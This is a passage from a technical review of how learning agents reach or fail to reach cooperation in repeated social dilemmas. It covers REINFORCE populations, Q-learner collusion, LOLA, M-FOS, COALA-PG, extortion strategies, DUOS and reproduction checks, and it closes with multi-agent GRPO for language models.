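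Noise can replace unequal learning rates in large populations. When Wolfe and Plotkin added random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05 to every update, populations with equal rates also ended up near generous tit-for-tat. But of 1,000 isolated pairs with noise, 98.9% had still fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, while the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the disturbances in the pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.001.

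### Leaving a bad partner

Russell and colleagues study agents that cannot reciprocate, because each one has a single probability of cooperating regardless of what happened before. A fixed rule for changing partners, Out-for-Tat, takes the place of reciprocity. Two agents stay together if both have just cooperated, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random. After each episode, the learner updates by REINFORCE.

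The effect is easiest to see in an episode of two rounds. Let $\mu$ be the population's average probability of cooperating and $V$ the variance of that probability across agents. Suppose the learner cooperates in the first round with a partner that cooperates with probability $y$. With probability $y$ the two stay together, and otherwise the learner gets a new partner. The expected probability that its partner cooperates in the second round is

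$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot y+(1-y)\mu\big]=\mu+V.$$

If the learner defects in the first round, it always gets a new partner, and the figure is just $\mu$. Cooperating in the first round therefore costs $c$ and brings back $bV$, while cooperating in the second round costs $c$ and brings back nothing. The total advantage of cooperation is

$$bV-2c.$$

Cooperation rises on average only if this is positive. The variance is largest, at 1/4, when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so $b$ must exceed $8c$. The prisoner's dilemma with $b=2$ and $c=1$ is far from meeting this requirement. Russell and colleagues state only the weaker requirement that $b$ exceed $4c$.

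If $b=10$, $c=1$, and half the agents cooperate 5% of the time and the other half 95%, the variance is $V=0.45^2=0.2025$. The advantage is then $2.025-2=0.025$, so both groups learn to cooperate slightly more. The mostly cooperative group is already near 100% and soon slows down, while the other group speeds up. As the gap between them narrows, the variance falls, and learning stops at $V=0.2$. By then the groups cooperate about 6.5% and 96% of the time, so average cooperation has risen only from 50% to 51%.

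Russell and colleagues prove more generally that, under the average dynamics, the population becomes more cooperative if the advantage is positive at the start, but stops short of full cooperation. The reverse rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, gives the same two-round advantage, because a defector then risks being stuck with another defector.

Longer episodes relax the condition, since a good partnership can last for more rounds. For $H$ rounds, the total advantage is at least

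$$(H-1)(bV-c)-c.$$

In very long episodes, this bound requires only $bV > c$, which is possible when $b > 4c$. The true requirement can be lower, because the bound includes only one round of each partnership's future.

In the population with groups at 5% and 95%, their equations imply that in very long episodes the mostly cooperative agents learn to cooperate more if $b/c$ is above about 1.4, and the mostly defecting agents only if it is above about 4.7. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, the gap between the two groups would therefore widen.

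In simulations of two-round episodes with 1,000 agents, $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, the population did split into a cooperating and a defecting cluster. One set of runs started with a variance of 0.05, so $bV-2c$ was −0.05 and the average update initially favoured defection. Noise in the individual REINFORCE updates then spread the agents out, which raised the variance enough to make $bV-2c$ positive.

A higher learning rate strengthens this effect. When all agents started out cooperating half the time, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperating cluster. These agents used no baseline, which makes their updates noisier. A good baseline might make cooperation harder to start by removing some of the noise that makes the agents different.

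### Partners who rarely meet again

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* that agents can also reach cooperation without choosing their partners. They gave 1,000 gradient learners memory-one strategies and equal learning rates. They used the same payoffs as Piche and colleagues, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

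When the agents learned in 500 fixed pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, because a few pairs learned to cooperate. When every agent got a new random partner before each update, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3. Reaching 3 took about 100,000 updates per agent when the starting strategies were concentrated near 0 and 1, and about a million when they were uniformly random.

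The dynamics resemble those in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Most agents drift towards defection, but a few remain near tit-for-tat. Those few later gain by cooperating more with each other, and they make cooperation worthwhile for the agents that meet them.

Equal learning rates lead to cooperation here but to defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulation without noise. Learning from one random partner at a time may act as a kind of noise and explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because McAvoy and colleagues derive an equation for an infinite population that contains only average gradients, and its numerical solution for reactive strategies also comes close to the maximum payoff. The two models also differ in their payoffs and step sizes, and the papers don't establish which difference matters.

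Changing partners can help agents coordinate in ways other than mutual cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 9 and a lone cooperator earns −1, so two players do best by taking turns defecting, which gives each an average of 4. Fixed pairs mostly defected, medium-sized groups learned to cooperate, and large groups learned to take turns.

Changing partners hurts in battle of the sexes, a game in which two players do best if one insists on its own preference and the other gives in. Fixed pairs soon settle who plays which role, but agents that keep switching struggle to. These findings all come from simulations and numerical solutions, not from a convergence proof.

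### Q-learners

REINFORCE adjusts a policy directly. A Q-learner instead keeps a table of estimated action values and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took a small step towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners that share a table and remember one round can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. The starting estimates must be optimistic in a particular way, and the discount factor must exceed $c/(b-c)$, which is the condition from an earlier section for this strategy to be strict.

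With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.6$, one set of starting values that works, if the players never explore, is the following.

1. After mutual defection, the table gives 1.5 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. Both players defect and earn 0, so the 1.5 sinks. When it drops below 1, both switch to cooperating.
2. After mutual cooperation, the table gives 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. The players therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the 4 sinks towards 1.9. When it drops below 3, both keep cooperating.
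3. The estimate for continued cooperation now rises from 3 towards 5, its true value, so neither player switches again.

The cooperation depends largely on the shared table. Both players switch actions at the same moment, so neither ever loses reward by cooperating alone. They also never learn how to respond to a lone defection, because none occurs. That part of the strategy keeps its starting values, which favoured defection everywhere.

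Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with a little random exploration and small enough learning steps, the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy of step 2 with high probability. In their experiments, a 20% exploration rate prevented cooperation entirely. Neural-network Q-learners also reached win-stay, lose-shift after initial training against a random player. The proof doesn't cover players with separate tables, although the paper cites simulations in which such players cooperate most of the time.

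When competing sellers cooperate, buyers pay higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the best-known result. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learners in a simulated two-seller market settled on prices above the competitive level. The sellers appeared to have learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices but dispute that explanation. When they stopped the learning and tested the finished policies, they found that the punishment deters only price cuts that no profit-maximising seller would choose. In their account, high prices last because the sellers never try the profitable price cuts. The high prices can also be fragile. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites a study in which prices became competitive again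 when the algorithms met sellers they had not trained with.

Results for Q-learners don't always carry over to policy gradient. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) compares the two in a small pricing model. Across 18 settings, policy gradient reached a collusive point in none of 265 final checks, while the Q-learning rule of Calvano and colleagues did reach such points. Policy gradient could maintain collusion that the researchers installed in advance, but only if the policies were nearly deterministic. Grim trigger behaves similarly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it attracts only learners that already cooperate reliably.

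Part of the reason may be how each method treats an action it has stopped taking. A Q-learner returns to the action as soon as the alternative has a lower estimated value, whereas a policy-gradient learner is slow to return because the gradient for an action shrinks with the probability of taking it.

### The conditions compared

| Result | How agents learn | What cooperation needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
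| Wolfe and Plotkin | Exact gradient against everyone | Varied starting strategies, and unequal learning rates or noise | Simulation, with proofs for some stages |
| Russell and colleagues | REINFORCE, from own rewards | A suitable rule for changing partners, and enough variance in cooperation | Proof for average updates, and simulation |
| McAvoy and colleagues | Exact gradient against one partner at a time | Varied starting strategies, and frequent new partners from a large group | Simulation and numerical solution |
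| Bertrand and colleagues | Q-learning in self-play | A shared table, optimistic starting values and little exploration | Proof, and simulation |

The three policy-gradient results all depend on differences between agents. If every agent started by defecting unconditionally, none of these mechanisms would produce cooperation. Noise could create differences, but in Russell and colleagues' model the noise vanishes as agents approach pure defection. The Q-learners can reach cooperation from a policy of always defecting only because their optimistic estimates lead them to try something else.

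The results also differ in how much the agents must know. Only Russell and colleagues' agents use ordinary REINFORCE, and they depend on a partner rule imposed from outside. The agents in the other two policy-gradient models need exact gradients, so they must either know their co-players' strategies or estimate the gradients from a lot of play.

Unequal learning rates do not help in every social dilemma. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulates 448 agents that always produce a shared resource and 192 that only consume it. The agents use Q-learning to decide where to move, and crowding lowers their rewards. Total welfare was 2,199 when they moved at random and 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate. It fell to 1,599 when the producers learned four times as fast as the consumers, because the producers crowded together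 around the richest spots.

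## Learners that take other learners into account

Independent policy gradient leaves out how a player's behaviour affects what its co-players learn. Several methods add this effect to the gradient, which should change the outcome if its omission is why learners settle on defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to influence a co-player's learning, and therefore its later behaviour.

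### The LOLA update

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A naive player 1 improves its return against player 2's current policy. A LOLA player improves its return against the policy player 2 will have after one more naive step,

$$J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}J^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

If the step is small, this return is approximately

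$$J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^\top\nabla_{\theta^2}J^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

Player 1's parameters appear inside $\Delta\theta^2$, because player 2 learns from episodes in which player 1 took part. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA direction,

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J^1+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}J^1\big)^\top\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}J^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, and the second is the effect that independent REINFORCE leaves out. Its last factor, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}J^2$, is an off-diagonal block of the Jacobian of the joint update field, which measures non-stationarity. LOLA thus treats the drift in its decision problem as something it can steer. (The derivation ignores one further dependence, that of $\nabla_{\theta^2}J^1$ on player 1's own parameters.)

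Three games from earlier sections show what the extra term does.

**One-shot prisoner's dilemma.** The extra term is zero, so a LOLA player learns to defect exactly as a naive one does.

In one-shot matching pennies, where $a$ and $b$ are the distances of the players' probabilities from one half, LOLA changes player 1's update direction from $4b$ to $4b-16\eta a$, which adds a pull towards the equilibrium. If both players use LOLA with equal step sizes, their update is identical to the extragradient method.

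**Repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Suppose both players use reactive strategies and start out cooperating half the time whatever happens. Player 1's ordinary gradient is $-0.5$ for both $p$, its probability of cooperating after cooperation, and $q$, its probability of cooperating after defection. The extra term adds $2\eta$ to the first and subtracts $2\eta$ from the second, so the two components become

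$$-0.5+2\eta\quad\text{and}\quad-0.5-2\eta.$$

Player 1's reciprocity now rises from the first update, and if $\eta$ exceeds 1/4, $p$ itself rises while $q$ falls, which is movement towards tit-for-tat. Becoming more reciprocal lowers player 1's current payoff, but it makes player 2's next step towards defection smaller.

### What LOLA achieved in 2018, and what it needs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners with exact gradients averaged a payoff of −1.06 per round over 50 runs. On the payoff scale used here, that is 0.94, compared with 0.02 for naive pairs. Most LOLA learners learned something close to tit-for-tat. With gradients estimated from sampled episodes, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 on the original scale, and their payoffs varied more between runs.

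In repeated matching pennies, naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies that their co-players could exploit. LOLA learners reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases with exact gradients and 93.2% with sampled ones.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner. Converted to the payoffs used here, the results were as follows.

| Pairing in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | First learner earns | Second learner earns |
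|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA, whichever kind of co-player it faces. Second-order LOLA, which models its co-player as a LOLA learner, does no better than the simpler version. This comparison covers only a few gradient-based rules, and Foerster and colleagues expected that other methods could exploit LOLA.

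The method also requires a lot of information. Its sampled version estimates the mixed second derivative from products of the two players' scores,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid s_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid s_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big],$$

where $r^2_t$ is player 2's reward. Player 1 therefore needs its co-player's rewards and its parameters. It can fit a model to the co-player's observed actions instead, at some cost in accuracy. In a grid-world game where taking coins of the other player's colour hurts that player, LOLA agents with access to the true parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents with fitted models did so about 60% of the time.

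LOLA also assumes that the co-player is naive, so when two LOLA learners meet, each predicts a step that the other doesn't take. They cooperate anyway, which was puzzling, and later work on extortion helped to explain why.

### The three parts of the gradient

LOLA looks one step ahead. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a longer chain of policies, in which all players update after each batch of episodes. Player $i$ chooses its initial parameters $\theta^i_0$ so as to do well later in the chain. Write $\tau_\ell$ for what happens after $\ell$ updates and $G^i(\tau_L)$ for player $i$'s return after $L$ updates. The gradient of the expected return is

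$$\mathbb{E}\Big[G^i(\tau_L)\Big(\underbrace{\nabla\log\pi(\tau_0\mid\theta^i_0)}_{\text{current policy}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\theta^i_\ell)}_{\text{own learning}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\nabla\log\pi(\tau_\ell\mid\theta^{-i}_\ell)}_{\text{co-players' learning}}\Big)\Big],$$

where every derivative is with respect to $\theta^i_0$.

The first part has the form of a REINFORCE estimate, except that the return comes from a later point in the chain. The second accounts for how player $i$'s starting policy affects the policies it will learn. The third contains the co-players' log-probabilities, which dropped out of the ordinary policy gradient because they didn't depend on player $i$'s parameters. Here they do, because the co-players computed their later parameters from episodes with player $i$.

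A small zero-sum game shows how much the third part can matter. Player $i$ picks a number $v$, its co-player picks a number $w$, and player $i$ receives $vw$ from its co-player. Both then take one gradient step, and player $i$ wants to do well after that step. If $w$ starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, player $i$ gets

$$(v+0.1)(1-0.1v).$$

The best starting choice is $v=4.95$, which earns 2.55. A player that accounts for its own learning but treats the co-player's new number as fixed increases $v$ until it reaches 10. At $v=10$, the co-player's step brings $w$ down to 0, so player $i$ earns nothing, less than the 0.1 it would earn by starting at $v=0$. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on a game of this kind, leaving out the third part of the gradient worsened performance as training went on, while the full gradient found a winning strategy.

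In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) separately ablated the corrections for an agent's own learning and for its co-players' learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, plain policy gradient reached cooperation in 8% of cases, and adding only the own-learning correction left the figure at 8%. Methods that included the co-players' learning reached 32–37%. This supports the diagnosis that independent learners struggle because they ignore their co-players' learning, but only in part, since about two thirds of attempts still failed when it was included.

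The effect is similar in the stag hunt, where the full gradient raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. LOLA's formula shows why. With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, it adds $16\eta x$ to a player's gradient, where $x$ is the player's own probability of hunting stag. This pushes the player towards stag from almost every starting point, because a player that hunts stag more often teaches its co-player to do the same. With $\eta=0.05$, the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 12.5% to 28%.

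Correcting for co-players' learning can move the point where learners settle. At an equilibrium inside the space of policies, a player's own gradient vanishes, but the correction term generally doesn't. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading the term out once the learners are close to a good equilibrium, after which ordinary policy gradient converges by the theorem of Giannou and colleagues. Fading made little difference in Shcherbinin and colleagues' stag hunt, where 42.5% of attempts succeeded with it and 41.25% without it.

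### Making the co-player's learning part of the game

LOLA and Kim and colleagues' method both differentiate through the co-player's update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, which instead treats that update as part of the environment. Its agent plays a larger game in which each move is a whole episode of the original game. The state consists of all the players' current policies, the action is the agent's policy for the next episode, and the reward is the agent's return in that episode. Since the co-players' learning rules determine how the state changes, the agent can learn how to influence the co-players through ordinary reinforcement learning.

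In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner that averaged −2.14. With the payoffs used here, these averages are 1.49 and −0.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative enough, and then exploited it. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which earns at least 0 per round.

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that an M-FOS agent trained against naive learners commonly learns to exploit them, while two M-FOS agents that learn to shape each other reciprocate.

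Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), which goes further by merging the larger game and the original one.

1. The agent plays $M$ episodes with the same co-players. Each episode consists of $B$ games in parallel, because a learner usually needs a batch of games for each update.
2. After every episode, the naive co-players update their policies using all $B$ games. The agent's parameters stay the same.
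3. In each game, the agent chooses actions using the record of all the episodes so far. It can therefore notice how its co-player is changing and respond.
4. After the last episode, the agent takes one policy-gradient step on its total reward over all $M$ episodes, and then starts again with new co-players.

Joined together, the $M$ episodes form one long episode of an ordinary decision problem. The policy gradient for this problem is

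$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l}\nabla\log\pi^i(a^b_l\mid h^b_l)\Big(\frac1B\,R^{b}_{\text{now}}+\frac1B\sum_{b'=1}^{B}R^{b'}_{\text{later}}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $h^b_l$ is the record of game $b$ up to step $l$, $R^b_{\text{now}}$ is the remaining reward in the current episode of game $b$, and $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b'$.

The estimator treats the two rewards differently because an action affects them in different ways. Within the current episode, an action can affect only its own game. Afterwards, the co-player's update carries the action's influence into all $B$ games, so the estimator has to count rewards from all of them. Any one action's influence on that update is roughly proportional to $1/B$, because the co-player averages over its batch. The estimator therefore sums the contributions from the $B$ games, since averaging them would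 make the incentive to shape the co-player vanish in large batches.

COALA-PG's gradient contains no second derivatives, for the same reason that REINFORCE doesn't need to know an environment's transition probabilities. The co-player's learning rule is part of those transitions, so it drops out when we differentiate the log-probability of the whole sequence. LOLA calculates how the co-player's next learning step will respond, while COALA-PG tries different actions and observes what the co-player later does, so COALA-PG needs neither the co-player's parameters nor its learning rule.

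This approach needs a lot of data. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, each estimate used 128 batches of 16 games, each with 20 episodes of 10 rounds, or more than 400,000 rounds per update for 3,000 updates. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that differentiating through an accurate model of the co-player can give more detailed information, but can do harm if the model is wrong.

How an update weights the current episode's reward against the benefits of shaping seems to affect whether agents cooperate. The policy-gradient version of M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed it from its code, lacks the factor $1/B$ on the current episode's reward. With 16 parallel games, this makes the reward's relative weight 16 times too large. In a population that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, neural networks trained with COALA-PG learned to cooperate with each other, whereas the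 same networks trained with the M-FOS rule learned to defect. The original M-FOS experiments in this game used exact returns for each episode.

### Extortion, and how it can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues returned to exact gradients and memory-one strategies to find out why awareness of learning leads to cooperation. Learning-aware agents that faced only naive learners learned to extort them, even if they started out always defecting.

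An extortion strategy rewards cooperation just enough to keep it worthwhile for the co-player. With the payoffs used here, one such strategy cooperates with probability 5/7 after the co-player cooperates and never cooperates after the co-player defects. Its reciprocity is 0.71, above the threshold of one half, so a naive learner's gradient points towards cooperation. Once that learner always cooperates, it earns 0.43 per round and the extorter earns 1.29, three times as much. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion strategies matched the learned policies much more closely than they matched random ones.

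When two agents that had learned extortion met, they became cooperative instead. We can see how this happens with two copies of the strategy above, each following its own ordinary gradient. At first cooperation does not last, because neither copy ever cooperates after a defection. But both have reciprocity above one half, so each would gain by cooperating more. Since every round follows a defection, they first learn to cooperate after one, and $q$ rises. Each then has some cooperation to return, so $p$ rises too. If both take small steps of equal size, they end at $p=1$ and $q=0.29$, where they always cooperate.

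Greedier extorters stop changing before they fully cooperate. Two that start at $p=0.6$ become less reciprocal as they learn to forgive. Once their reciprocity falls to one half, neither has an incentive to change, and they settle at cooperating in just under a quarter of rounds.

These two results suggest that agents need naive learners as a reason to abandon defection and other extorters as a reason to stop extorting. In the experiments, learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other in mixed groups but continued to defect in groups of only learning-aware agents. Learning-aware agents keep their parameters fixed throughout a sequence of episodes, so without naive learners in the group, no agent sees a co-player learn. Their gradients then contain no information about how defection affects a co-player's future policy, as is also true of independent learners.

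Always defecting isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group. An agent that starts out always defecting gains by sometimes cooperating after its co-player has cooperated, because this teaches naive learners to cooperate. Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium either. Agents that started with it moved to strategies that shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

The same account explains LOLA's success. A LOLA learner simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's actual policy. With only a few steps of look-ahead, the simulated learner stays close to the real co-player, which is also trying to extort, so the update responds to both a naive learner and an extorter. With 20 steps, the simulated learner moves far from the real one, and Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA learners then earned little. The two were trying to extort each other rather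 than defecting unconditionally, since their policies still extorted a newly created naive learner. Adding the ordinary policy gradient against the real co-player improved their results.

### Learning within an episode

If agents need a co-player that adapts while they watch, in-context learning may be enough. A sequence model, a network that bases each action on the history so far, can adapt this way during an episode without changing its parameters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used in-context learning in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* to remove the separation between naive and learning-aware agents.

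The agents were small recurrent networks that played episodes of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a memory-one strategy with randomly drawn probabilities, without being told which kind of co-player it faced. One version of the experiment used an ordinary independent actor-critic method, in which each agent maximised its own reward and treated everyone else as part of the environment. Across 10 random seeds, these agents learned to cooperate with each other. So did agents trained with a second method, which planned using a learned model of the game.

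Removing the random strategies, so that agents trained only against each other, led to mutual defection. Keeping those strategies but telling the agents whom they were facing, including a fixed co-player's exact probabilities, had the same result. The agents did not need to work out a co-player's strategy during play in either case.

Weis and colleagues tested the mechanism in stages. Agents trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify their opponent's strategy within an episode and play the best response. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents, whose parameters were now frozen, learned to extort it. When two extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

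When the co-player adapts within the episode, the reward-to-go already includes the benefits of shaping its behavior, so the REINFORCE gradient needs no extra term. The update rule can stay the same if the policies have enough memory and using it earns them more reward against the training population.

The evidence for the plain method is weaker in the last stage. Pairs of extorters trained with actor-critic moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. This didn't happen with the mixed population in the main experiment, for which Weis and colleagues reported the best settings from a hyperparameter search.

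### A discovered update rule

Lee and colleagues used learning to design the learning rule itself. In their method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), one network takes the agent's own record of play and payoffs after each match and outputs a change to the agent's policy network. They trained the first network with a REINFORCE-style gradient to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches. The training partners included copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies, and later also learners trained to exploit it. Once trained, the rule takes neither the co-player's policy nor its payoffs as input.

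These experiments use the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Piche and colleagues, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A DUOS agent and a naive learner both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

A control experiment shows that DUOS's final policy doesn't produce this cooperation by itself. Lee and colleagues held that policy fixed from the first match against the same naive learner, which ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's reward in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37 per round. The naive learner had cooperated because of the way DUOS's policy changed over the 50 matches, which is good evidence of shaping.

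Copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. This is limited evidence that selfish learners can cooperate, because training against copies credited the rule with the average of both players' returns. M-FOS provides a better test, because in Lee and colleagues' runs each agent trained on its own reward. Two M-FOS agents that trained at first mostly against naive learners, and later only against each other, earned 2.99 out of a possible 3.

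Training only against naive learners gives very different results. The table lists average rewards per round from the tournament, in which M-FOS and SHAPER had trained this way. SHAPER, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, uses one recurrent policy across many episodes.

| Method | Earns against a naive learner | Naive learner earns | Earns against M-FOS | M-FOS earns |
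|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | – | – |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| LOLA with a fitted model | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| COALA-PG, reconstructed | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

Against DUOS, the naive learner earned less than the 1 per round that mutual defection gives. LOLA shared the gains with it almost equally. M-FOS and SHAPER, which had learned to exploit naive learners, earned less than half of what mutual cooperation gives when they played each other.

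Exploitation doesn't always leave the naive learner worse off. Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in a small grid world where apples grow only if an agent cleans a river. Naive learners did most of the cleaning for the COALA-PG agents, but earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods.

### Which results have held up

Before running the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the methods they wanted to enter. For most of these checks, they decided in advance what would count as a pass.

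| Method and result checked | Outcome |
|---|---|
| LOLA, cooperation in pairs | Reproduced: −1.04 per round, against −1.06 in the original |
| M-FOS, exploiting a naive learner | Passed in both runs |
| SHAPER, exploiting a naive learner | Fell slightly short: 2.97, with 3.15 needed |
| COALA-PG, exploiting naive learners | Passed |
| COALA-PG, cooperation in a mixed population | Failed: 0.035 on a recovery score, with 0.5 needed |
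| LOQA | Failed: 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's settings |
| Advantage Alignment | Failed: 0 of 6 runs |

LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness) and Advantage Alignment shape a co-player using estimates of how much it values its actions, without differentiating through its learning update.

A failed reproduction doesn't prove the original result wrong. Neither COALA-PG nor the prisoner's dilemma experiment for Advantage Alignment has released code, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild both. But the failed reproduction of COALA-PG concerns an important claim, that selfish learning-aware agents come to cooperate in a mixed population. Weis and colleagues' result supports that claim with a different set-up, but it isn't independent confirmation because Meulemans and other members of the COALA-PG team also worked on the study.

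The evidence is strongest that a learner can influence a naive co-player's learning to its own advantage. LOLA, M-FOS, COALA-PG and DUOS all do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using quite different methods. There is also evidence from the reproduced LOLA result and the M-FOS pairs that two selfish shapers can cooperate, but this depends on how far ahead the agents look and whom they train against. Independent learners ignore their influence on each other's learning, which partly explains why they defect in this game. An agent that accounts for this influence has a reason to make its co-player cooperate, but it has a reason to cooperate itself only if the co-player also rewards cooperation.

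## Neural-network agents: grid worlds and language models

Most of the learners discussed so far have a few parameters and choose between two actions. Large neural networks can play games in which cooperation takes many steps, and language models start with tendencies learned from human text instead of random probabilities. Either difference might affect whether agents cooperate, but in experiments to date neither has reliably kept independent learners from defecting.

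### Grid worlds

In a grid world, agents move around a small map one square at a time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced one called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples that are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no direct reward, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the rival is gone.

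The agents were independent Q-learners that used neural networks to estimate action values. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones, treating each policy as a single action, and the resulting payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma. A second game, in which two wolves hunt prey, also produced a prisoner's dilemma. But the same change to the set-up encouraged cooperation in one game and discouraged it in the other, so a payoff table can leave out something that affects learning.

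Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a grid world called the Coin Game. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point and spares the other agent a loss of 2, the same numbers as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. If both agents take every coin, they score zero on average, because each coin gives one agent 1 point and half the coins also take 2 points from the other.

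Recent studies use independent policy gradient mainly as a baseline. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, compared it with their method, DRIVE, which produced more cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the two-player Coin Game. DRIVE agents use the same policy gradient but exchange part of their rewards. If one player keeps defecting alone, the exchange in effect swaps the two players' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a lone defector would then get −1 and a lone cooperator 2, so cooperating would earn 2 more than defecting whatever the co-player did. The exchange works only if agents report their rewards honestly.

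### Policy gradient for two language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE can treat the whole message as one action, whose score is the sum of the tokens' scores.

Developers often train language models with a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which uses the group baseline from the background section and so samples several responses to each prompt. This takes a lot of compute in a game with several rounds, because each new prompt contains the whole game so far and would need its own group of responses.

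Piche and colleagues solve this by playing $K$ complete games from the same random seed, which fixes every chance event in the environment. The advantage of player $i$'s message in round $t$ of game $k$ is estimated by

$$\hat A^{i,(k)}_t=G^{i,(k)}_t-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m\ne k}G^{i,(m)}_t,$$

where $G^i_t$ is the player's discounted reward from round $t$ onward. By then the games have usually diverged, so the average over the other games is not the value of the player's current situation. It doesn't depend on the message that the formula evaluates, so it adds no bias, but it removes less noise than the exact value would.

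In this multi-agent GRPO, each player's messages get credit only for that player's own rewards. The method is independent REINFORCE with a group baseline. One network plays both sides, and each side's update treats the other side as fixed. The updates change only adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model.

### Three games

All three games last ten rounds. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. This game probably appears in the models' training data, so the prompts omit its name and call the actions A and B.

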